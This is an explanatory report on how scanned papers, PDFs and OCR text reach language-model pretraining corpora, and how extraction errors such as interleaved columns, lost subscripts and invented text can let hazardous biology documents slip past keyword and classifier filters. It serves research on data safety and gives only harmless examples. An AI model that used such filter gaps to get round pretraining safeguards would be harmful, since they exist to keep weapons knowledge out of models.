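# Scanned papers, PDFs and OCR text in pretraining data filtered for hazardous knowledge

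## PDFs, character recognition and hazard filters: the basics

A language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. Some developers use a hazard filter to remove material about biological, chemical and other weapons from the corpus before training starts. Much of the technical writing that such a filter should find is in PDF files. Software first has to convert these files to text, either by decoding characters stored in the file or by recognising letters in a picture of the page. A filter that works on words can check only the converted text.

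### What a PDF stores

Adobe released PDF in 1993 so that a document would look the same on any screen or printer. A PDF stores each page as a series of drawing instructions, such as selecting a font and size, placing a glyph (the printed shape of a character) at a given position, drawing a line or painting an image. The program that writes the file lays out the paragraphs beforehand, setting where lines break and where columns fall. O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. Text and Fonts*, from a handbook on the format, describes the design as a middle ground, in which the file keeps fonts and the spacing of characters within a line but need not record the layout of whole paragraphs.

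*olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a toolkit for converting PDFs to text, shows how a PDF stores the paper's own title. The word "olmOCR" takes up six records, one per character. The first gives the letter o, a bold font, a size of about 24.8 points and a position roughly an inch from the left edge of the page. The second places the l about 16 points further right. Nothing in these records marks the six characters as one word, or the word as part of a title. Human readers recognize the title by its large letters and its position at the top of the page, and software has to infer it from the same clues.

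Web pages, unlike PDFs, are written in HTML, which wraps each piece of text in tags that name its role (heading, paragraph, table cell). The browser works out the line breaks when it displays the page. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes building a training corpus from PDFs alone, contrasts HTML's tree of tags with the PDF's bare drawing commands. The difference matters most on a page with two columns. A program can follow HTML tags to collect each paragraph whole, but in a PDF it must work out that the last line of the left column continues at the top of the right one, and that two lines side by side are unrelated.

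PDFs can also carry structure tags. Version 2.0 of the format added tags for sidebars, page numbers and line numbers, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. But tags are optional, and a file without any can look perfect on screen.

A PDF stores characters as numeric codes, which the font translates into shapes. An extractor may need a separate table to convert the codes back into letters. If that table is missing or wrong, the extracted text can be gibberish even though the page looks fine to a reader.

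### Born-digital files, scans and character recognition

A born-digital PDF is made from a computer file, such as a word-processor document, and contains machine-readable characters, known as the text layer. Most PDFs are born-digital, according to Poznanski and colleagues. A scanned PDF is made from paper, and its pages are images with no text that a program can search.

Many scans also have a text layer, so the division is not clean. Someone ran character recognition on the page images and stored the output invisibly with them. The quality of that text depends on the software available at the time. An extractor that copies the layer also copies its errors, and the stored characters may not show whether an author typed them or a program produced them twenty years ago.

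Optical character recognition, or OCR, converts page images into text. Research on it began in the 1950s, and the first commercial tools appeared in the late 1970s. Traditional systems find the lines and characters in an image and match the shapes to letters, often with help from a dictionary. Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image of the whole page and writes out the text.

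The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters in the output divided by the number of characters in the true text. For example, if OCR turns "sourdough fermentation" (22 characters, counting the space) into "sourdough ferrnentation", it has replaced the m with an r and added an n, so the rate is 2/22, or about 9%.

But one of the two words is now wrong, so the word error rate is 50%. The two rates can differ widely. A page of 3,000 characters with a character error rate of 1% has 30 errors, which might affect 30 different words or all fall in one smudged line. The character error rate also gives a misread comma the same weight as a misread digit in an oven temperature.

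### Why developers remove hazardous text

Pretraining corpora are far too large for anyone to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of hazard filtering, trained models on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from some 410 million documents, then on another 50 billion tokens of selected material in a late stage called annealing. This is a modest amount by the standards of commercial models.

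Removing text before training is one of several ways to keep a model from helping with a weapon. Developers can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to erase what it has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods act only after the model has learned the dangerous material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering the corpus is more resistant. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of its own study, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI explains that a model that has never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

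By 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or produce biological weapons, and OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Goldman (2025) reported in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that OpenAI had also disclosed filtering the pretraining data of its open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Most leading laboratories now do some basic safety filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

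Developers filter for different things, though, and "safety filtering" does not always cover information about weapons. The developers of Beam, a model from late 2026, removed sexual content and personal data from its corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists drawbacks of filtering, including high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the facts that lower the barrier to a biological threat are often the same facts that enable vaccine development. It proposes leaving the hazardous sentences in the corpus, putting a marker in front of them, and training the model to refuse based on what it has learned.

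### Proxy knowledge and WMDP-Bio

A published exam on how to build a weapon would itself be hazardous, so researchers who test hazard filters publicly use questions about proxy knowledge, which is expert knowledge that is harmless enough to publish but close to the dangerous kind. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions on material that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous information. They reasoned that a model without the proxy knowledge would probably lack the dangerous knowledge too. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. Four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%.

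Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had set aside as too sensitive to publish while writing the test. They later gave these to two models, before and after unlearning, and the scores were similar to those on the public questions. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the private questions had the same multiple-choice form. A high score does not make a model dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than recalling facts. A low score is more reassuring, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that it does not demonstrate that a capability has gone. Some of the questions are also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used a subset of 868 questions, which excluded those that three language models had guessed from the options alone.

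Along with the test questions, Li and colleagues released 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Filter developers can use the two sets as labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

### Blocklists and classifiers

A blocklist is a list of terms whose presence gets a document removed or sent on for closer review. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from 15,231 of the proxy papers. They had a language model extract scientific terms unlikely to occur in general text, then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if proxy papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged a document only if it had at least two matches, partly because some of the terms are ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as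 "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase". About 92% of pretraining documents had fewer than two matches and went straight into the corpus.

The keyword check is a plain search for strings of characters, so it takes little enough compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it does not consider what the text means. *Mark, Don't Erase* points out that hazardous and benign texts in virology and chemical synthesis share much of their vocabulary, so keywords alone cannot separate them.

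A classifier is a trained model that gives a text a score, here the probability that it is hazardous. It learns from labelled examples and can use the combination of words in a passage, whereas a blocklist depends on single terms. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents. Besides the labelled papers, these included ordinary web pages and versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because a classifier trained only on journal articles might fail on other kinds of text. In the two-stage version of their filter, the classifier examined only the documents that the blocklist had caught. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed any document with at least two blocklist terms.

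A classifier-based filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter might remove 160 documents, 80 of them hazardous, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. With a threshold of 0.01, it might remove 490 documents, 98 of them hazardous. Recall would rise to 98%, but precision would fall to 20%, and the corpus would lose 392 harmless documents.

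Developers who worry more about missing hazardous documents than about discarding harmless ones will choose the low threshold, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They set theirs at 0.0105, so a score of little more than 1% was enough to remove a document. Their blocklist also favoured recall over precision, with 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision on test documents derived from the labelled papers. It therefore missed about one hazardous document in fifty, and roughly four in ten of the documents it flagged were harmless. Precision dropped to 44.02% when they added web pages to the test, but that drop is partly an artefact of drawing those pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged.

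Recall is harder to estimate than precision. Researchers can estimate precision by inspecting a sample of what the filter removed. Estimating recall also requires knowing what the filter missed, so in practice they measure it on labelled documents, and the figure holds for documents similar to those.

### The page and the extracted text

Scanned papers may not resemble them, for a reason that has nothing to do with their subject. In 2025 a phrase that means nothing, "vegetative electron microscopy", drew attention in published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The digitising process had joined a word from one column to a word from the next. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* supplied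 the two lines: the left column discusses the "vegetative cell wall", and the right one mentions an examination by electron microscopy. (A translation error probably helped the phrase along later, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.)

A filter works on the text the extractor produces, so extraction errors can change what it catches. As a harmless example, suppose "vegetative cell wall" were on a blocklist. If the extractor ran two columns together and turned the printed phrase into "vegetative electron microscopy", the search would find no match. Extraction can also produce a listed term that isn't on the page. A recall of 98% on one set of texts therefore carries over to scanned papers only as far as extraction has preserved the words the filter depends on.

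## How much scientific text reaches training through PDFs

Extraction errors can weaken a hazard filter only on the part of a corpus that came from PDFs. PDFs make up less than 1% of the files in a typical web crawl. In one well-documented training corpus, they make up about 2% of the documents but almost 14% of the tokens. The token share is the best guide to how much a model could learn from PDFs, because models train on tokens.

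### PDFs in web crawls

Most public corpora draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. PDFs make up about 0.6% of its recent snapshots, according to Hugging Face, and corpus builders largely ignored them for years.

PDFs take up a much larger share of the archive's storage than of its captures. *1 MB limit question/observation* (Nagel, 2019) put them at 0.7% of captures but 14% of storage in the May 2019 crawl. *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available* (Wyatt, 2023) gave similar figures for early 2023, 0.8% and 11.85%. Storage is a poor measure of text, though, because most of the bytes in PDFs belong to images and embedded fonts.

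Common Crawl also limits how much of any one file it saves, since some web addresses serve endless streams, such as internet radio. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and is now 5 MiB, according to Common Crawl's *Content is truncated*. A text web page rarely reaches either limit, but a PDF full of photographs or scanned pages easily can. In the early 2023 crawl, 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete, against about 2% of HTML files. An incomplete PDF can lose more than a few pages, because the index that software uses to find its contents is usually at the end of the file.

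The share of text affected is higher than 25.6%. Wyatt's article announced a corpus of 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, for which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had downloaded complete copies of the truncated files from their original addresses. Researchers can use these copies to work out how much text the affected files contain. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that the old limit truncated 23.06% of the documents in a 2021 Common Crawl corpus, and that these documents held 63.08% of the text. Their median size was 2.62 MB, compared with 190 KB for the rest.

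The 63% is all the text in truncated PDFs. Some of it may be recoverable from the part of each file that Common Crawl saved, but a developer who discards these files loses all of it. Under the newer 5 MiB limit, truncation would still affect 5.94% of the documents and 30.19% of the tokens.

Scans are probably overrepresented among the truncated files. Hugging Face labelled a sample of PDFs by whether they needed OCR, and 83 of the 232 truncated files did (36%), compared with 144 of the 1,388 complete ones (10%). The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a page stored as an image takes far more space than one stored as characters.

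To build FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried to download the truncated files again. It retrieved 162 million of the 303 million candidates, and 137 million of those were usable. The success rate was much lower for older crawls because many of the links had died. Combining these files with about 1.3 billion PDFs that Common Crawl had saved whole, and removing exact duplicates and corrupted files, left a pool of 1.29 billion. The finished corpus has about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents and covers more than 1,000 languages.

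PDFs account for 0.6% of the crawl but can supply trillions of tokens. FinePDFs does not show how much of this text is scientific, and it also includes government papers, company reports and manuals. A developer who uses it still has to decide how much of it to mix with text from other sources.

### Olmo 3's training data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the training data of its Olmo 3 models and a table of the tokens' sources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a purpose-built crawl for PDFs, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and did not bypass paywalls. The crawl collected 238 million unique files, of which about 101 million remained after text extraction with olmOCR and several rounds of cleaning.

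In the main stage of pretraining, these PDFs supplied 805 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens (13.6%) but only 83.8 million of 3.87 billion documents (2.2%). Both shares were lower in the larger pool from which the developers drew the training text. Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool* lists PDFs as 972 billion of that pool's 9.31 trillion tokens (10.4%) and 101 million of its 9.97 billion documents (1.0%). The shares rose because the developers left out almost half of the web text but used most of the PDF text.

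Olmo 3's second scholarly source is arXiv, a repository of papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Authors usually upload the source files of their papers, written in the typesetting language LaTeX. These files are already text, so a developer can use them without extracting anything from a PDF. They supplied 50.8 billion tokens, or 0.86% of the total.

PDFs provided 94% of the tokens from the two sources (805 of 855.8 billion). Their share of the pool is higher, at 98%, because the developers repeated the arXiv text, using each token about 2.4 times on average.

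The share of Olmo 3's scientific text that came from PDFs may be lower than 94%, because many journals also publish papers as web pages. Any that the crawl picked up are among the 4.51 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, where the table does not separate them from shops and news sites. For illustration only, if papers made up 1% of the web tokens, the PDF share would be 89%, and if they made up 5%, it would be 74%.

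Some evidence suggests that the proportion is low. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, observe that general web crawls mostly collect HTML pages, which for a scientific paper often means only the abstract. The full text may be in a linked PDF that the crawl never saved or the corpus builder discarded. Biomedicine could be an exception, because PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, displays many of them in full as web pages. Hardly any biology papers arrive as LaTeX, so the main comparison in that field is between PDFs and web pages, which is not the comparison the 94% figure describes.

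### The later stages of training

After the main stage, Olmo 3's developers ran two shorter ones. They midtrained the models on selected text and synthetic exercises, then trained them to handle long inputs. The table gives the amounts for the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two.

| Stage | All tokens | Tokens from PDFs | PDF share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
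| Midtraining | 100 billion | 5 billion | 5.0% |
| Long-context training | 50 billion | 17 billion | 34% |

The 34% includes two kinds of PDF text. Unaltered text made up about 18% of the long-context stage, and documents into which the developers had inserted synthetic exercises, such as questions about how often a word occurs, made up another 16%. The remaining 66% came from the midtraining mix, which also contains some PDF text. If the sample kept that mix's proportions, PDF text made up about 37% of the stage in total.

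PDFs matter here because they are a good source of long documents. The developers' entire pool for this stage, 639 billion tokens, came from PDFs.

The two later stages add only about 22 billion PDF tokens to the main stage's 805 billion, but they may have more influence than their size suggests. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on the later stages when removing test questions from their data, citing research which found that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A hazardous document in the long-context stage could therefore be memorised more strongly than the same document in the main stage. This is an inference from work on test questions and may not hold for technical knowledge.

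### How scientific the "science PDFs" are

This collection contains more than science and academic writing, although Olmo 3's developers call it "science PDFs" and list its contents as academic documents. Its history and geography section includes scholarly work, such as an article on Swedish labour history, but also a guide to a collection of letters in a college archive, the annual report of a town's officers, and what appears to be a page of newspaper headlines. These documents are unlikely to contain laboratory science, but they still count towards the 13.6%.

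Placeholder Labs, which publishes a pool of academic text for pretraining, filtered the same collection more strictly. It kept documents that reached a minimum score, showed evidence of being academic and had cleanly extracted text, then removed duplicates. This left 35.2 million documents with 418 billion tokens, about 35% of the collection's documents and 43% of its tokens.

If the same 43% applies to the text that Olmo 3 trained on, academic PDFs made up about 5.8% of the main stage. This estimate is rough because the developers sampled some topics more heavily than others. Even under this narrower definition, PDFs would still account for 87% of the tokens from academic PDFs and arXiv combined, far more than LaTeX.

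The stricter selection probably undercounts academic text, because it requires clean extraction and so excludes genuine papers whose text is garbled. Old scanned papers are the most likely to be excluded, and they are also the papers a hazard filter is most likely to misclassify. For studying filters, 418 billion tokens is therefore better treated as a low estimate of the academic text in the collection.

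### Earlier and parallel corpora

Before Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's models were trained on scientific papers mainly through peS2o, a dataset derived from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC). The first version of S2ORC, described in *S2ORC* (2019), covered 81.1 million papers. It had PDFs for 28.9 million of them and provided full text from PDFs for the 8.1 million that were open access. LaTeX source was available for 1.5 million. The rest was largely abstracts and bibliographic records. By May 2026, S2ORC had parsed text for about 15.7 million papers, according to *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026).

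Most documents in peS2o are abstracts, although people often describe it as a collection of about 40 million papers. *peS2o* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) lists 38.97 million documents, of which only about 8.3 million are full papers. These make up 21% of the documents and about 86% of the words. An abstract rarely describes a procedure in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so the document count greatly overstates how many papers a model could learn a method from.

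Soldaini and Lo extracted the full papers with GROBID, a program that uses machine learning to find the parts of a scholarly PDF. They kept section headings and paragraphs and removed figures, tables and references. Titles and abstracts came from Semantic Scholar's records. They also excluded anything published before 1970, reasoning that such papers often come from OCR and contain irreparable errors. They checked abstracts for words broken up by stray spaces, as in "A b stra ct", and dropped any with more than four matches.

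These rules kept most old scanned papers out of peS2o. Ettinger and colleagues replaced it with their own PDF collection for Olmo 3, and they describe no limit on a document's age. The newer corpus has much more text from PDFs, and probably more from old scans.

The scholarly part of *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) is peS2o, which contributes 70 billion of the corpus's roughly 3 trillion tokens. The next table compares Dolma with Olmo 3 and with Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text.

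| Corpus | Scholarly part | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | peS2o | 0.9% | 2.3% | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, main stage | Science PDFs | 2.2% | 13.6% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | Open Science | 3.7% | 14.1% | Langlais and colleagues |

The three rows do not measure quite the same thing. Part of the increase from Dolma to Olmo 3 comes from the looser definition of a science document. With the stricter selection, the figure would rise from 2.3% to about 5.8%.

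The Open Science part of Common Corpus has 281 billion tokens in 19.2 million documents, including theses, book reviews and clinical trials as well as papers. About two-thirds of the tokens come from documents found through OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work whose links generally lead to PDFs. The collection contains only openly licensed work, so it is little guide to how a developer less strict about licensing would obtain papers. Common Corpus also has 201 billion tokens from the US patent office, which it classifies under law. Counting only the science part therefore leaves out patents, which can describe technical procedures in detail.

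Langlais and colleagues also collected a far larger amount of digitised cultural material. Old books and newspapers account for 886 billion tokens, or 44% of Common Corpus. Much of this text comes from OCR, and the team built several tools to detect and correct OCR errors.

Institutional Books is a similar source, with 983,004 volumes that Google scanned from Harvard's libraries for its books project. The original release contains 242 billion tokens of OCR text. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) describe a cleaned and annotated version with 217 billion tokens. They did not run OCR again, so mistakes in individual words remain.

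Developers have already trained on these books. They supplied 97.7% of the tokens for TypewriterLM, a 2026 model of English from before 1913, and the developers of K2-V2, a modern reasoning model, used them as long documents in midtraining. The books and newspapers show how much OCR text is available for training, but most of this text is old, so they are a poor basis for estimating the amount of modern laboratory science.

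### Undisclosed corpora and the methods literature

These figures all come from developers who publish their training data, which the companies behind the most capable models generally do not. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training text, not even its size. The makers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen had released model weights, but not the data or enough detail to reproduce it.

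Olmo 3's 13.6% is therefore one documented example and may not match the industry average. A company's share could be higher if it has processed PDFs on a larger scale, or lower if, for instance, it licenses papers from publishers in a structured format that needs no extraction.

For hazard filtering, PDFs' share of all training tokens is only a proxy for the share of the methods literature that arrives through PDFs. Methods literature here means protocols, the methods sections of papers, and other texts that explain how to carry out a procedure.

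PDFs' share of a corpus can differ widely from their share of the text on a particular topic. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, of which 136 billion come from PDFs. Suppose it also contains 2 billion tokens of detailed instructions for fermenting bread dough, of which 1.6 billion come from PDFs. PDFs would then supply 13.6% of the corpus but 80% of the instructions.

The published tables do not give this second share for any real subject. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their PDFs into 24 topics, but a topic such as science and technology includes both popular articles about yeast and laboratory protocols for growing it. Common Corpus groups its scholarly text by source. Neither scheme separates descriptions of a result from instructions for obtaining it.

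The available information about sources allows only a rough estimate of how much scientific text comes from PDFs. Procedures are mostly in the full text of papers, so the millions of abstracts in web crawls and in peS2o add little. LaTeX files also add little outside the fields that use arXiv. Both facts suggest that PDFs supply a larger share of the methods literature than the 13.6% they supply of all tokens. Papers and protocols published as web pages lower the PDF share of the methods literature by an unknown amount, which could be large in biomedicine.

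Olmo 3's data is public, so researchers could estimate the share directly. They could sample harmless methods papers from a catalogue, search the corpus for each one, and record whether it appears as PDF text, LaTeX, a full web page or only an abstract. The dataset of classified sections from S2ORC could help them count the words in methods sections separately from those in introductions and discussions.

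Such a count would have to allow for papers that appear more than once. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates from web pages and PDFs in separate passes, so the same paper could remain in both forms. A filter might then remove the clean web version but miss a badly extracted PDF, and the model could still learn from that copy. It would therefore be as useful to know what proportion of methods papers have at least one copy from a PDF as what proportion of tokens come from PDFs.

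## How a PDF page becomes text, and what goes wrong

Corpus builders can turn a PDF into text in three ways. They can copy the characters stored in the file, combine those characters with a model that recognises page layout, or have a vision-language model transcribe an image of the page. The methods differ greatly in cost and make different mistakes, so the errors in a corpus depend on which method its builders could afford for each file.

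### Parsing the text layer

The method that takes the least computation uses only the text layer. A program such as PyMuPDF or pdfminer reads the drawing instructions and collects every character with its font, size and position. It joins characters that are close together into words, and words at the same height into lines. It then infers the rest of the structure from rules of thumb, for example that large type probably marks a heading and that neighbouring lines probably belong to the same column.

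In tests for FinePDFs, Hugging Face found that the fastest parser, pypdfium2, took 0.0043 seconds per page. That is more than 200 pages a second on an ordinary server, without the expensive GPUs used to run large models.

If the font's table of letters is correct, the extracted letters will be too, because the program copies codes and doesn't have to tell an l from a 1 by its shape. Most errors occur when the program infers spaces and structure. Loose spacing can produce "A t t h e S how", an example from Hugging Face's instructions for grading extracted text. Some PDFs had a tab, a carriage return and a non-breaking space in place of an ordinary space, and Hugging Face could not identify why. Complex layouts, tables and formulas often come out scrambled, and a scan without a text layer yields no text.

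A text layer can also be full of characters and still be useless. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes building a Tamil language model partly from PDFs of books. One 225-page book for learners of spoken Tamil yielded 320,902 characters, none of them in Tamil script. Its Tamil was either spelled in Latin letters or stored in a legacy encoding, an old scheme in which the code for one letter can display a different one. A program that checks only whether a file contains text would accept this book.

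### Layout pipelines

The open-source programs Docling and MinerU also use an image of the page. A small model finds blocks in the image, such as paragraphs, tables, figures and captions. The program then assigns the characters in the text layer to these blocks, puts the blocks in reading order, runs specialised tools on some of them and joins the results. The characters still come from the text layer, so they are as reliable as a parser's, and column layouts are usually handled better.

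The extra step is slow. In Hugging Face's tests, Docling took about 2.5 seconds per page, even with only its layout model switched on. Storing that model's numbers at lower precision cut the time to 1.39 seconds, still more than 300 times as long as pypdfium2 takes. Hugging Face chose Docling anyway because it consistently ranked first when small language models were trained on the output of each of seven extractors. For builders with less computing power, Hugging Face recommends PyMuPDF4LLM, which is almost eight times as fast as Docling and close in quality.

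Pipelines still break up words, get the reading order wrong, and handle tables especially badly. If the layout model draws one box across two columns, their lines can interleave. If it mistakes a paragraph for a page header, the paragraph may vanish, because corpus builders usually strip headers.

### Transcription by a vision-language model

The third method ignores the text layer, so it works on scans as well as born-digital files. Examples are olmOCR, from the Allen Institute for AI, and RolmOCR, from the company Reducto. The software first renders the page as an image. In olmOCR 2, the October 2025 version, the longer side of the image is 1,288 pixels. A model then divides the image into small squares, converts them into image tokens, and writes the text one token at a time, basing each one on the image and what it has written so far. It stops when it produces an end marker.

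Small print is hard for these models because each image token represents a fixed area of the page. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) report in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that, at 150 dots per inch, one token in a newer model covers three or four characters of ten-point type but about twenty of four-point type. When they shrank the pages from about 1,240 tokens to 266, the model's pass rate on tests of long passages in tiny type fell from 92.3% to 7.9%. Subscripts and footnote marks are also very small, so they are probably among the first things lost at low resolution.

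RolmOCR processed 5.17 pages a second for FinePDFs on an H100, a high-end GPU. At the measured rates, a million pages would take a little over an hour with pypdfium2, 2.2 days with RolmOCR and 16 days with the faster version of Docling. Docling was still cheaper than RolmOCR for Hugging Face, because it runs on ordinary processors, which cost far less than GPUs, and many can work at once.

The price of the GPU method has since dropped. IT之家's *AI模型大幅降低古籍数字化成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face ran eight models on 850 pages of historical material. The cheapest cost less than $0.10 per thousand pages, or less than $100,000 for a billion pages. RolmOCR, released in April 2025, cost about $0.51 per thousand, according to DoNews' *AI文字识别成本骤降* (2026), a machine-written brief on the same test. OCRia-1, the model that Rangapur and colleagues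 describe, processes about ten pages a second on a newer GPU than Hugging Face used.

### How FinePDFs decides which files need OCR

Hugging Face could not afford to run RolmOCR on every file in 2025, so it sent scans to RolmOCR and everything else to Docling. It sorted the files with a classifier trained using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier predicts whether a PDF needs OCR from the features of eight random pages and some facts about the file as a whole.

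Hugging Face trained and tested the classifier on the 1,620 labelled PDFs described earlier, of which 227 needed OCR. On the fifth held back for testing, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.71, against 0.67 for the detection rule built into MinerU. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of scans that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of files it sends to OCR that need it). A score of 0.71 could mean that both are 71%, or that recall is 90% and precision is 59%. Hugging Face set the threshold to favour recall as far as its GPU budget allowed, so the final system is probably closer to the second case. The test set was also small, with only about 45 scans if it had the same mix as the whole sample.

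The damage from sending a file to the wrong tool depends on the file. A scan with no text layer comes out of Docling empty or nearly empty, so the developer loses its contents, but no hazardous text gets past the filter. A scan with a text layer from old OCR is a bigger problem, because Docling copies the old errors into the corpus. These files may also be the hardest to sort. Sending a born-digital file to RolmOCR wastes GPU time and replaces reliable text with a model's transcription.

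The decision also applies to the whole file, even when only some of its pages are scanned. Suppose a 200-page thesis has a ten-page scanned appendix. A random sample of eight pages will miss the appendix about 66% of the time, and the sampled pages will then give the classifier no evidence that any part of the thesis needs OCR.

The sorting matters more for some sources than for others, because the share of PDFs that need OCR varies. Only about one in seven of Hugging Face's labelled files needed it. Of the 8,053 PDFs that Kumaresan and colleagues downloaded from the Tamil Digital Library, 5,006 (62%) contained only page images or had an empty text layer. The share in a collection of older journals could well be closer to the library's than to the web's.

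### Kinds of extraction error

The table lists the main kinds of error. All the examples are made up except the last, which comes from FinePDFs.

| Error | On the page | In the extracted text | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped characters | modern oven | modem oven | OCR of small or blurred type |
| Missing letters | flour | our | A font table without an entry for the joined letters "fl" |
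| Split word | sourdough | sourd ough | Loose spacing, or a hyphen at the end of a line |
| Joined words | bread flour | breadflour | Tight spacing |
| Changed Greek letter | β-carotene | B-carotene | OCR, or a faulty font table |
| Lost subscript | CO₂ from the dough | CO from the dough | OCR of very small type |
| Interleaved columns | "Knead the dough / for ten minutes" beside "Water the beans / every morning" | Knead the dough Water the beans for ten minutes every morning | Wrong reading order |
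| Repetition loop | Stir well. | Stir well. Stir well. Stir well. | Vision-language models |
| Substituted word | rye bread | rice bread | Mostly vision-language models |
| Invented text | A page with only decorative handwriting | Three paragraphs about networks in society | Vision-language models |

Even the smallest of these errors can change a fact. Losing the subscript in "CO₂" turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. If "10⁶ yeast cells" loses its superscript formatting and becomes "106 yeast cells", the quantity is off by a factor of nearly ten thousand, although every digit is right. Interleaving the text of separate columns can make a page unreadable even when every word is spelled correctly.

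Minor extraction errors are common even in a carefully built corpus. Hugging Face trained a small model to grade extraction quality in FinePDFs from 0 to 3, where 3 is clean text and 2 means small problems such as stray spaces. Keeping only text that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64% of the data. The grades are estimates based mostly on the opening of each document, so they show only roughly how common the problems are.

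Repetition loops affect only models that write text token by token. Once the model has written the same line a few times, another repeat becomes the most likely continuation, and the model may never produce the end marker. RolmOCR sometimes repeated itself until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. Hugging Face added a check for repeated lines, words and characters that stopped such runs early and raised the speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second.

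*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reduces loops in another way, by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A low temperature usually gives better transcriptions but more loops. The software therefore starts at 0.1 and, whenever the transcription of a page fails to end, tries again at 0.2, 0.3, and so on up to 0.8.

### Invented text on blank pages

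While reading RolmOCR's output, Hugging Face's team noticed fluent passages unrelated to the source page. The model produced them for blank pages and for pages that were mostly pictures. For one page that had only some decorative handwriting, it produced three paragraphs on how networks of relationships shape modern society.

This happened on about 0.1% of pages, and the invented passages always began with the word "The". Checking every page image with a large model was impractical, so the team used the opening word to pick out suspicious pages. It then used a second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether each of these pages was blank or contained only pictures. If so, the team deleted the text.

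The method relied on how one model's invented text starts, which may differ in other models. It also could not catch a sentence invented in the middle of a real page. Hugging Face warns that vision-language models sometimes make up names, tables or entire pages in ways that are hard to detect, and the 0.1% does not include those cases.

Poznanski and colleagues found one cause in their own system. A bug had removed every blank page from the first olmOCR's training data, so the model produced text for blank pages too. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so a developer choosing an OCR model by that score could not have told the two versions apart.

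DoNews reports that some newer models still wrote text for blank pages in van Strien's 2026 test. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which compares models on old books, scores nearly empty pages separately because models differ most on them. A model that reads full pages well can still invent a lot of text on nearly empty ones.

### Why fluent errors are harder to find

When older OCR misread a shape, the result often looked wrong. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) includes a passage in which 4% of the characters are wrong and "picture" has become "pi&ure". A reader would notice that error, and a spell checker or a simple rule about symbols inside words would find it too.

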